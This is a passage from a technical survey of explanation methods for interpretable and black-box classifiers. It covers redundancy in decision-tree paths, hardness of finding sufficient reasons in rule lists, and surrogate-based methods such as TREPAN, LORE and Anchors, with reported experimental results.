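A better learning algorithm cannot always remove redundant conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves this with a classifier that predicts 1 if at least one of m features is present. A tree tests one feature at a time, so whatever order it uses, it must have a path on which the first m − 1 features it tests are absent and the last is present. That path has m conditions, but the last one alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction.

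In the same paper, Izza and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs in practice by training trees on 67 public data sets with two programs. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in trees from Interpretable AI, a recent tool designed to produce readable trees, contained at least one unnecessary condition. For ITI, an older program, the figure was 46.9 per cent. The affected paths covered about 20 per cent of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 38 per cent for ITI. In published trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree, between 55 and 75 per cent of paths were affected. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) lists the eight paths of one of these trees, which predicts the outcome of tic-tac-toe games. Six contain at least one unnecessary condition, including a path of five conditions of which only two matter.

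Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends on that definition. The path "I, not D, H" is computationally faithful because it records exactly what the loan tree did: the tree tested the applicant's debt and would have skipped her credit history if her debt had been low. The sufficient reason "I and H" instead identifies which of her features guarantee the approval. Rudin's claim that a readable model provides its own faithful explanation still holds, but we can't assume that the record of the steps is also the shortest correct answer to the question "why was I approved?"

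For rule lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested explanations that combine the fired rule with one false condition from each earlier rule. They used lists learned by CN2, the covering algorithm from the previous section. On the worst-affected data set, a program could remove about half the conditions on average, and the rest would still guarantee the prediction. This figure probably overstates the problem because, by their description, the experiment added conditions even for earlier rules with the same prediction, and a careful reader would leave those conditions out.

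### Why finding a sufficient reason can be hard

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding a sufficient reason for a rule list is NP-hard. A construction from their paper shows why. It starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known method solves this quickly for every formula. Take the formula "(p or q) and (not p or r)". We can turn it into a rule list with one rule for each way of breaking it:

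```
if not p and not q, predict 0
otherwise, if p and not r, predict 0
otherwise, predict 1
```

The list predicts 1 for exactly those inputs that make the formula true. An input that makes the first part of the formula false, such as one where p, q and r are all false, gets a prediction of 0. If no input makes the formula true, the list always predicts 0 and no feature needs to be fixed, so the only sufficient reason for this prediction is the empty set. If some input does make the formula true, every sufficient reason for this prediction must contain at least one feature value. A fast method for finding sufficient reasons would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

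It is similarly hard to work out how to overturn a prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change to the features would change a list's prediction is NP-complete, so it is as hard as satisfiability.

Trees are much easier because each way to reach a different prediction is an explicit path. A program can try dropping each condition in turn and check whether the remaining conditions allow any of those paths, which takes little time even for a large tree.

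Although the problem is hard in the worst case, software can solve it for ordinary lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained CN2 five times on each of 72 data sets, which produced lists of 6 to 2,055 rules. A program built on a solver for logical formulas found every sufficient reason for every case in the data, taking at most 30 minutes per list. The hardness matters more for people, because a readable model was supposed to let them do without such a program.

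### Conflicts and redundancy in rule sets

The rules in a rule set have no hidden negations, but they can conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses the term negative overlap for two rules that have different predictions and can both apply to the same input. For example, "if I, approve" and "if not H, reject" both apply to an applicant with a stable income and a short credit history. Neither rule by itself accounts for the result, regardless of how the classifier resolves the conflict.

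Siala and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of redundant condition:

- A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the other conditions in its rule, together with known facts about the inputs. If only adults can have a salary, then "over the age of 10" is locally redundant in a rule that already requires a salary.
- A condition is globally redundant if it does not follow in this way, but dropping it would extend the rule only to inputs that other rules with the same prediction already cover. If we read the loan tree as a rule set, "not D" is globally redundant in "if I and not D and H, approve". Dropping it adds only the applicant with all three features, whom "if I and D, approve" already covers.

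With these definitions, they prove when a reader can trust the fired rule as the reason for the prediction, assuming each condition requires one feature to have one specific value. If the fired rule conflicts with no other rule, its conditions are enough to guarantee the prediction. The fired rule is a sufficient reason if no two rules in the set conflict, no rule is superfluous, and the fired rule has no redundant conditions.

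Rules that give the same prediction as the default need extra care because they can include unnecessary conditions. Suppose a set contains "if a and b, approve" and "if not a, reject", and approves everyone else by default. These rules do not conflict, but condition a alone guarantees approval, because the default approves anyone who has a but not b.

Siala and colleagues then checked whether common tools produce models that meet these requirements. They trained rule sets with Orange and with Boomer, which adds up the votes of its rules. They also trained decision trees with Interpretable AI and with scikit-learn, a Python library that builds trees greedily. A solver checked whether any possible input could satisfy both rules in each pair with different predictions, then tested each condition for redundancy. It had up to an hour per model.

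| Models | Number trained | Conflicting pairs, on average | Models with globally redundant conditions | Share of conditions globally redundant in those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange rule sets | 127 | 50% | 13 | under 1% |
| Boomer rule sets | 180 | 99% | 20 | under 1% |
| scikit-learn classification trees | 196 | none | 175 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI classification trees | 177 | none | 135 | 10% |

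Each input to a tree follows exactly one path, so a tree cannot have conflicts, and the conditions on the path are always enough to determine the prediction. But paths often contain redundant conditions. The solver found at least one in every scikit-learn classification tree it finished checking, and it ran out of time on the other 21. The rule sets from Orange had few redundant conditions but many conflicts, so a rule that fires may not be enough to determine the prediction.

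The conflict percentages look more alarming than they are because they are shares of pairs of rules with different predictions, not shares of inputs. A pair counts as conflicting if any possible input satisfies both rules, even if no such case ever occurs. Two rules that test entirely different features almost always conflict in this sense, and Orange's rules had at most three conditions on average, so a high figure was likely. The study does not report how many real cases fell under conflicting rules, which is what someone receiving an explanation would want to know.

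The figure for Boomer is even less informative. As Siala and colleagues acknowledge, Boomer's rules vote together by design, so no single rule is supposed to determine the prediction. Its rule sets also had 49 different outputs on average for a task with only one label. The outputs are therefore probably numerical votes, in which case two rules that favour the same class with different strengths would count as a conflict. Still, the result shows that citing one matching rule is a poor way to explain a Boomer prediction. Siala and colleagues also found conflicts between anchors, the local rules that Ribeiro and colleagues' method produces.

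### Can a reader simply check a short list?

Defenders of readable models can reply that this matters little for a list of four rules. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as lists get longer, so it implies nothing about a particular short list. The CORELS list from the previous section supports this reply. It predicts a new charge for men aged 18–20 (first rule), people aged 21–22 with 2–3 prior offences (second rule) and anyone with more than 3 prior offences (third rule), and no new charge for everyone else. The list distinguishes three age groups, two sexes and three ranges of prior offences, so a lawyer could check all 18 combinations in a few minutes.

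Even here the fired rule can mislead, so the lawyer would still have to check. A 30-year-old woman with one prior offence gets the default prediction, which has no conditions and so doesn't explain her result. Her single offence rules out the second and third rules, and either her age or her sex rules out the first. The prediction therefore has two sufficient reasons, her record combined with her age and her record combined with her sex.

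For a 20-year-old man with five prior offences, the first rule fires. His age and sex are a sufficient reason for the prediction, but so is his record alone. If the court told him that his age and sex led to the prediction, it would describe the program's steps correctly, but he would get the same prediction at 40. Moving the third rule to the top would change which rule fires for him, but it would not change any defendant's prediction, since the first three rules all predict a new charge. CORELS would give both versions the same score, so the score provides no basis for choosing one explanation over the other.

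The reply is therefore right about short lists, as long as the reader checks the whole list instead of quoting one line. The experiments on rule lists don't count against it, because Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out methods that learn the very short lists Rudin recommends. They had considered these methods, but a couple of rules with a few conditions would not have been of interest for their work. Many rule models are much longer, though. The Orange rule sets in Siala and colleagues' study had 175 rules on average, which is too many to check by hand.

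Marques-Silva anticipates a similar reply about trees, that redundant conditions do no harm if the tree is small. He answers that if redundancy were acceptable, we might as well list every feature as the explanation. This goes too far, because one unnecessary condition out of three adds little for a reader to consider. His objection is stronger for large trees, including some in medical research. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease whose longest paths contain 19 tests. On one of these paths, which ends in a diagnosis of the disease, at least 10 tests were unnecessary. A doctor who took that path as the explanation would study ten findings that could not have changed the diagnosis, given the other nine.

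## Rules read from a simpler copy of the black box

A neural network has no rules to read, so one way to get rules is to fit a readable surrogate to the network and read the surrogate's rules. Hidden negations and redundant conditions cause the same trouble here as in any list or tree, and the surrogate may also predict differently from the network.

### Using a network's units or only its outputs

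Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) sorted the early methods by how much of the network they use. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit of the network and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

A unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. A single unit can compute the loan model if stable income (I), low debt (D) and long history (H) each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2. A decompositional method looks for sets of inputs that are enough to reach the threshold, and here it finds "I and D", "I and H" and "D and H".

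The number of rules can grow quickly with the number of inputs. A unit with 20 equally weighted inputs and a threshold of 10 needs 184,756 such rules, one for each way of choosing ten inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, mid-1990s) reports that methods of this type usually produced rule sets far too complex to understand. These methods also assume that every hidden unit behaves roughly like an on-off switch, which isn't true of all networks.

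### TREPAN: a tree that imitates a whole network

Craven and Shavlik's own method, TREPAN, is pedagogical. It needs nothing from the network except answers, so it could also copy other kinds of classifier. It builds a decision tree as follows:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces their recorded classes with the network's answers.
2. It picks the leaf where further growth could improve fidelity most. The score for a leaf is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets wrong.
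3. It adds artificial examples that satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf, and queries the network for their classes.
4. It chooses a test that separates the classes well, and splits the leaf.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the leaves almost certainly contain one class each or the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 3 is the main advantage over ordinary tree learning, which has few examples left by the time it reaches the lower branches. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before every split. However, it draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can create combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

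TREPAN can also use m-of-n tests, such as the loan model's 2-of-3 rule. To build one, it starts with the best single condition and tries adding others. On the loan table, "I" has a gain ratio (a measure of how well a test separates the classes) of 0.19. Extending the test to "I and D" raises the gain ratio to 0.38, and "at least two of I, D and H" raises it to 1, the maximum. The finished tree has one test and two leaves, whether the lender's program counts features or looks up the answer.

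Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, limiting each tree to 15 tests. They compared it with C4.5, a standard tree learner, which they trained on the recorded classes. All figures are percentages of test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene transcription starts) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
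| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

TREPAN was more accurate than C4.5 on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Copying a network was therefore a good way to learn a tree, but the promoter figures cast doubt on whether the tree explains the network. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4 per cent, and they disagreed on 14.3 per cent. With two classes, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so both were wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75 per cent of cases. The tree therefore reproduced about two in five of the network's mistakes. Someone investigating why the network misclassified a piece of DNA would usually find that the tree classified it correctly, and so could not explain the mistake.

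### What an average hides

A simpler surrogate, "approve if I, otherwise reject", where I is a stable income, agrees with the loan model on six of the eight possible applicants. It wrongly approves the applicant who has only a stable income, and wrongly rejects the one who has low debt and a long history but no stable income. If such applicants are rare, the surrogate's fidelity is close to 1, but its explanation is still wrong for them.

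One safeguard is to check that the surrogate and the black box give the person concerned the same class. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) makes this a condition for a valid explanation in ILLUME, a method that can fit one tree to a learned encoding of the data and translate the tree's paths into rules about each person's original features.

This check is easy and worth making, but it isn't enough. The surrogate passes it for an applicant with I and D, because both the surrogate and the loan model approve her. But the surrogate's rule, "if I, approve", suggests that her debt doesn't matter, when the loan model would reject her without low debt. A useful surrogate also has to agree with the black box on similar inputs.

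### LORE: a copy of the region around one input

LORE, short for "local rule-based explanations", fits a separate tree for each prediction. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) start from the idea that a model with a complicated boundary between classes may have a simple one near any given input. Earlier work on whole models used some similar steps. In *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya used a genetic algorithm to choose queries to a network before fitting a tree.

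LORE's genetic algorithm starts with many copies of the input x. In each of ten generations, it keeps the copies with the best scores, swaps feature values between some of them and replaces other values at random. The score of a neighbour z is

score(z) = [1 if f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [1 if z = x]

where f is the black box and d is a distance between 0 and 1. This favours inputs that are close to x, but not identical to it, and get the same class. A second run rewards a different class instead, by changing the first term to "1 if f(z) ≠ f(x)". LORE normally produces 1,000 neighbours, half from each run.

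For the loan applicant with I and H but not D, let d be the share of features that differ from hers. The applicant with all three features is one change away and also gets approved, so she scores 1 + 2/3, or about 1.67, in the first run. The applicant with only I is also one change away but gets rejected, so she gets the same score in the second run. The neighbourhood therefore contains inputs from both sides of the boundary.

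LORE then fits a decision tree to the neighbours and the black box's answers. The path that x follows through the tree becomes the rule. In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. The rule is "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny".

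The same tree provides counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the decision. LORE finds every path to the other class and counts the conditions that x fails. In the example, four paths lead to a loan. Two require a single change, either an income above 900 or a job as an employer. The other two require an age above 25 and either a car or a higher income. LORE reports only the paths with the fewest changes, so it treats becoming an employer as no harder than earning another 101. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented LORE's explanations to experts on European data-protection law. The experts disagreed about how helpful the explanations were, but criticised them for not making clear how changes other than the suggested one would affect the decision.

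A more serious problem is that the counterfactual rules come from the tree, and the black box may not follow them. To test this, Guidotti and colleagues made the smallest change that satisfied each rule and queried the black box again. In the 2018 experiments, the decision changed as predicted only 59 per cent of the time on average. The later paper reports 78 per cent on German credit data and 87 per cent on COMPAS data. At those rates, many applicants who did what the explanation suggested would be turned down again. One extra query would catch each of these failures before anyone received the advice. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning over surrogate trees, queries the black box to measure the fidelity of its counterfactual rules.

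### LORE against LIME and Anchors

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on census, COMPAS and German credit data, using three types of black box on each. They first checked how often each surrogate gave the same class as the black box to the person whose classification was being explained. LORE did better in six of the nine comparisons, with rates from 90 to 100 per cent, against 82 to 100 per cent for LIME. LIME's clearest lead was on a neural network trained on the census data, where it matched 99.8 per cent of decisions and LORE matched 91.8 per cent.

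LORE's fidelity figures look even better, but they depend on the data used to measure them. On German credit data in the 2018 paper, LORE's local trees scored 0.99, while a single tree for everybody scored 0.57. The 0.99 measures agreement with the black box on the artificial neighbours used to train the trees. On the actual people, the local trees matched the black box 92.5 per cent of the time, so about one person in 13 would have received a rule for a decision that the black box had not made.

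Anchors, the method that searches directly for a high-precision rule, doesn't have this problem, because its rule always predicts the black box's answer. Guidotti and colleagues found that Anchors' rules were more precise than LORE's but covered fewer cases. They also ran both methods ten times on each input and measured how much the rules overlapped, dividing the number of features two rules share by the number that appear in either. Neither method reliably produced the same rule for the same input. The overlap averaged 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors, depending on the data and the black box.

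### How the neighbours determine the rule

The loan model shows what can go wrong. Suppose we explain the approval of the applicant with all three features and create neighbours by changing one feature at a time. All three neighbours still have two features, so the model approves them. A tree fitted to these cases has a single leaf, "approve", so its rule has no conditions. Its fidelity is 1 on the neighbourhood but only 0.5 across all eight possible applicants.

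LORE avoids this problem because its second run searches for rejected applicants. The nearest ones are the three with a single feature. Together with the three approved neighbours, they give the tree two classes to separate, and the rule will be "I and D", "I and H" or "D and H". The three features are equally informative in this sample, so the choice depends on chance or on how the program breaks ties. All three rules hold without exception. But any two of them share only one of three features, an overlap of 0.33, which would count as a poor result in a stability test.

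Chance can also make the rule wrong. Suppose the search misses the rejected applicant who has only low debt. Every remaining neighbour with low debt is approved, so the tree produces "if D, approve". This rule has a precision of 1 on the neighbours but 3/4 on all eight applicants. LORE is unlikely to miss one of only eight inputs, but 20 yes-or-no features allow more than a million possible inputs, and LORE tests about a thousand.

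Much of LORE's advantage probably comes from having enough neighbours of both classes, whether or not a genetic algorithm generates them. In the 2018 paper's comparison of ways to choose neighbours, using the 100 nearest real cases gave an average fidelity of 0.86, and the genetic algorithm gave 0.99. A much simpler method, which added random cases and then duplicated some to balance the classes, reached 0.97 and matched the black box on the explained input slightly more often than LORE did (96.8 per cent against 96.2).

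### More neighbourhoods, or better ones

A later version of LORE reduces the role of chance by creating several neighbourhoods, five by default. It fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one. If one neighbourhood lacks the applicant with only low debt, the others probably include her. It also starts again if the merged tree disagrees with the black box on the explained input, and it lets users exclude counterfactuals that would require changing, say, age or race. In its developers' tests, the rules were shorter and more stable than the original's, with about the same fidelity. They covered more cases but were somewhat less precise, and each explanation took more than five minutes on average.

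Rasouli and Yu's *EXPLAN* instead tries to build one better neighbourhood. It draws 3,000 random cases based on the training data and fits a random forest to the black box's answers to estimate how much each feature contributes to each prediction. If a case differs from the explained input on a feature but that feature contributes about equally to both predictions, EXPLAN copies the input's value into the case. This brings the cases closer to the input while keeping the differences that matter to the prediction. EXPLAN then groups similar cases within each class, keeps the group around the input, and fills up the smaller class by creating points between existing ones. Finally, it trains a decision tree on these cases, as LORE does.

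Rasouli and Yu used the same three datasets as Guidotti and colleagues, again with three types of black box. The table shows the average of their nine results for each measure. The first two rows use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops sharply if a surrogate misses one of the classes.

| Measure | LIME | LORE | EXPLAN | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the black box on the explained input | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | – |
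| Fidelity on the method's own neighbours | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |
| Precision on nearby real cases | – | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overlap between rules from repeated runs | – | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

In the second row, each method is tested on neighbours it generated itself, so the comparison is not fair. LIME's low average comes mainly from the German credit data, where it scored between 0.04 and 0.22. Rasouli and Yu attribute these scores to neighbourhoods dominated by one class.

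LORE's trees fit their artificial neighbours almost perfectly, but its rules were wrong about 15 per cent of the real cases they covered. EXPLAN roughly halved that error. Part of the gain may come from EXPLAN's longer rules, which averaged 3.1 conditions to LORE's 1.8 and covered fewer cases. EXPLAN improved stability only slightly, and a person who asked twice about the same case could still get two rules that use different features.

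### Real cases instead of artificial ones

Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, argue that the problem comes from artificial data. They found that trees from LORE and EXPLAN contained "phantom branches", which no real case reaches. Following a counterfactual rule from such a branch may require a combination of traits that no real person has.

Their method, LUX, therefore relies mainly on real cases. It takes the nearest cases from each class, adds others from around the boundary and includes any dense cluster that overlaps with this selection. It creates artificial cases only where the black box's predictions are uncertain. When LUX builds the tree, it favours features that are important according to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. It also allows tests that compare two features, so one test can describe a slanted boundary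 that an ordinary tree would need a series of single-feature conditions to approximate.

Whether phantom branches are a fault depends on the purpose of the explanation. Bobek and Nalepa acknowledge that a developer looking for bugs may want to know how the model treats strange inputs. A loan applicant has little use for that information. LUX also needs real cases, which an outsider investigating a company's model may not have.

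Bobek and Nalepa compared the four rule methods on 57 data sets and ranked them on each, with 4 as the best rank. LUX had the highest average rank for fidelity, at 3.40, followed by LORE (2.54), EXPLAN (2.47) and Anchors (1.58). Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and some were tiny. On one breast-cancer data set, all four methods scored between 0.98 and 1.

LUX also ranked first for stability (3.31, against 2.88 for Anchors), but this lead was not statistically significant. Its lead in "consistency" was significant, but a high score there was almost guaranteed, because LUX uses SHAP to build its trees and the consistency results are identical to those for agreement with SHAP.

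The stability results from these studies are hard to reconcile. LORE was more stable than Anchors in all nine of Guidotti and colleagues' comparisons, but less stable in six of Rasouli and Yu's nine. EXPLAN had the best average in Rasouli and Yu's tests but came last in Bobek and Nalepa's. The studies differ in their black boxes, settings and definitions of stability, which may explain some of the disagreement. But each group's method did best in its own tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

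Recent work has continued to change the surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces LIME's weighted formula with a more flexible tree, because such a formula can miss a curved or stepwise boundary. The paper also lists instability under sampling among LIME's weaknesses. A more flexible surrogate doesn't fix this instability by itself and may make it worse, since it can fit the random variations in a particular sample more closely. *ReasonX* can use either one tree for the whole model or a local tree fitted to random neighbours. Explanations from the local tree are valid only for the one input the user asked about.

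## Anchors: searching for conditions that nearly fix the prediction

LORE and similar methods extract a rule from a tree that imitates the black box, so the rule may predict a class that the black box did not return. Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a rule without a tree. It adds one condition at a time, queries the black box to see how often the rule holds, and accepts the rule once its precision almost certainly reaches a chosen threshold, usually 95 per cent.

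### What LIME's weights leave out

The same researchers had already developed LIME, which alters an input many times, queries the black box on the altered copies and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs. Copies close to the original count most in the fit. The explanation is a list of numbers, one per feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many failures of such lists to choices that users rarely see, such as which altered copies count as local in LIME.

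A reader therefore doesn't know which inputs the weights apply to. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a neural network to classify sentences as positive or negative. It labeled "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight. Someone who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to push the prediction toward positive there too.

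The opposite mistake is possible as well. Take the loan model, which approves anyone with at least two of stable income (I), low debt (D) and long credit history (H). If we fit a weighted sum to all eight possible applicants and count them equally, we get

score = −0.25 + 0.5 × I + 0.5 × D + 0.5 × H

The score is above 0.5 for exactly the four applicants the model approves, so the formula matches the model's decision for every applicant. But a reader given the formula as a local explanation for one applicant could not know that it also works for the others.

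An anchor applies only to inputs that meet its conditions. For example, "If 'not' and 'bad' both appear, predict positive" makes no prediction about sentences that don't contain both words.

### Definition and guarantee

A rule A is an anchor for an input x if x satisfies it and its precision on the perturbation distribution is at least a threshold τ. For tables, the program holds the features in the rule fixed and takes the rest of the record from a randomly chosen real case. For text, the program in the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it pastes another picture over the parts the rule leaves out.

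Nobody can calculate this precision exactly for a complicated model, so the method estimates it from samples and requires

P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Setting τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05 allows two kinds of error. The model's prediction may change on up to 5 per cent of the altered inputs an anchor covers. There is also a chance of up to 5 per cent that the samples were misleading and the anchor's true precision is below 0.95.

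A rule that lists every feature value of x has a precision of 1, but it covers only inputs identical to x. The method therefore looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet the precision threshold. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) described an earlier version that looked for the shortest rule instead. Shorter rules usually cover more inputs, but not always.

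### The search

The number of possible rules doubles with every feature, so the program can't try them all. It works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. It extends each current rule by one condition that x satisfies, in every possible way.
3. It estimates the precision of these candidates and keeps the best ten.
4. It samples each of the ten further until it is confident that the precision is above or below τ.
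5. It records the anchor with the largest coverage so far and discards every candidate that covers no more than this anchor, since extra conditions can only reduce coverage.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no candidates remain.

Keeping several candidates at once, as CN2 also does, is called beam search.

Step 3 could take a great many queries, so the method reduces the number by treating the step as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws an altered input that satisfies the rule and checks whether the black box gives it the same class as x.

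An algorithm called KL-LUCB decides which candidate rules to sample. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of every candidate. To find the single best rule, it samples two candidates at each step: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the precision of the chosen rule is then within ε of the best candidate's. A version of the algorithm that selects several rules picks the ten for the beam.

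Ribeiro and colleagues used τ = 0.95, a beam of 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. They considered these values reasonable and left testing their effect to future work.

For the loan applicant with all three features, and with all eight possible applicants equally likely, the search goes like this:

| Conditions | Rules in the beam | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty rule | 0.5 | 1 |
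| 1 | I; D; H | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | I and D; I and H; D and H | 1 | 0.25 |

All three pairs are anchors. The only remaining candidate, "I and D and H", covers just 0.125 of the inputs, so the program discards it and stops. The pairs have equal coverage, so the program returns the one it reached first.

Ties like this may be one reason Anchors gives different answers on different runs. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, ran it 50 times on each of 100 defendants in the COMPAS data and got an average of seven different rules per defendant.

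Step 4 requires few samples for very precise rules and many for borderline ones. If every sampled input agrees with the rule, 59 samples are enough for a single test at 95 per cent confidence, because a rule with a precision of 0.95 would agree with 59 samples in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. If only 96 per cent of the samples agree, the type of bound that KL-LUCB uses requires about 2,700. In practice, the program needs more samples than this because it tests many rules repeatedly.

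The guarantee covers precision but not coverage or length. The beam search can drop the first condition of the best anchor before it adds the others. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) notes that the search has no proven guarantee of finding short rules. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) gives an algorithm with such a guarantee for models with yes-or-no features, but the guarantee assumes that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which is true of our eight applicants but not of real ones.

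### How often anchors hold and how often they apply

Besides a study with 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues ran simulations on three tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and whether a loan will go bad. They produced an explanation for each case in one part of the data and applied it to all the cases in another. A simulated reader of an anchor predicted only when the rule applied. One simulated reader of LIME applied the weights to every case, and another predicted only when the weighted sum gave a confident answer. The researchers tuned the confidence level for this second reader until LIME was as precise as the anchors. All figures are percentages.

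| Task | Model | Anchor precision | LIME precision, applied to everybody | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income | Boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income | Neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest | Logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest | Boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
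| Rearrest | Neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans | Logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans | Boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans | Neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors' average precision met the 95 per cent target except in two cases on the rearrest data, where it fell slightly short. One likely reason is that the search had checked the rules on artificial records, each spliced together from two people, while the test used real ones.

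Anchors did less well on coverage. An anchor for the neural network's rearrest predictions applied to about one released prisoner in 90. Tuned LIME covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine comparisons, which suggests that LIME's weights contain plenty of usable information. But the tuning relied on the test data, and the right confidence level varied between 67 and 91 per cent, so a reader couldn't have found it in practice. The main advantage of anchors is that the reader knows when an explanation stops applying.

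Low coverage matters less if a reader sees several well-chosen anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted a procedure from LIME that picks a set of explanations to cover as many cases as possible. For the boosted trees on the rearrest data, a random anchor covered 4.8 per cent of cases, while ten chosen this way covered about half. In their 2016 experiments, two anchors covered 65 per cent of cases on the income data and 81 per cent on hospital readmissions, so these complicated models behaved simply for most people.

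### Predictions near a boundary

Anchors are least helpful for close decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a married man with a high-school education and a blue-collar job. The model put the probability that he earned more than $50,000 at 0.57, and almost any change to his record would have reversed its prediction. His anchor has conditions on nine of the record's 12 features (country, capital losses, race, family role, marital status, age, sex, education and occupation), so it fits hardly anyone else.

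The rule is correct, but a reader can learn from it only that the decision was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be the better choice here, since its weights at least show which features pushed the prediction in which direction.

Most anchors are short. On health-survey data with 17 features, Amoukou and Brunel found that 704 of 991 anchors had a single condition, while 26 had nine or more and the longest had 16. People with long anchors have cases that could easily have gone the other way, so they may have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

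A very short anchor can also be uninformative. On data about employees who stay with a company or leave, the average anchor in Amoukou and Brunel's study had 0.82 conditions, so some must have had none. An empty anchor is correct if the model predicts "stays" for at least 95 per cent of employees, because the empty rule is then already precise enough. For the same reason, "if over 40, predict 'stays'" may seem to show that age matters even when its precision is no higher than the empty rule's. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models on balanced data, which largely avoids the problem. For other models, a reader should compare an anchor's precision with how often the model makes that prediction overall.

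### What "faithful by construction" covers

Ribeiro and colleagues call anchors faithful "by construction". The claim holds for behavioural faithfulness, with some limits. An anchor's prediction matches the black box's on x and on about 95 per cent or more of the altered inputs the anchor covers. That figure depends on how the program alters the inputs. The claim does not extend to computational faithfulness, because the search uses only the black box's outputs, and the loan model's counter and tree give the same outputs.

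A rule with 95 per cent precision can still fail for an entire group. Suppose the rule "if income is above 900, approve" covers 1,000 applicants, of whom the model rejects 50. If those 50 are the only applicants over 60, the rule is wrong about every older applicant and still qualifies as an anchor. Amoukou and Brunel avoid this by requiring the prediction to be stable at every point the rule covers, not just on average. In their tests, such rules were at least as precise as anchors and covered more cases, for instance 30 per cent against 23 per cent on COMPAS. However, these rules come from a random forest fitted to the data or to the model's predictions, so their guarantee depends on how accurate the forest's estimates are.

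In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what a person who already knows the prediction and the general type of model can deduce from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. For decision trees of unlimited depth on numerical features, they prove that an anchor that allows exceptions (precision below 1) rules out no such pattern.

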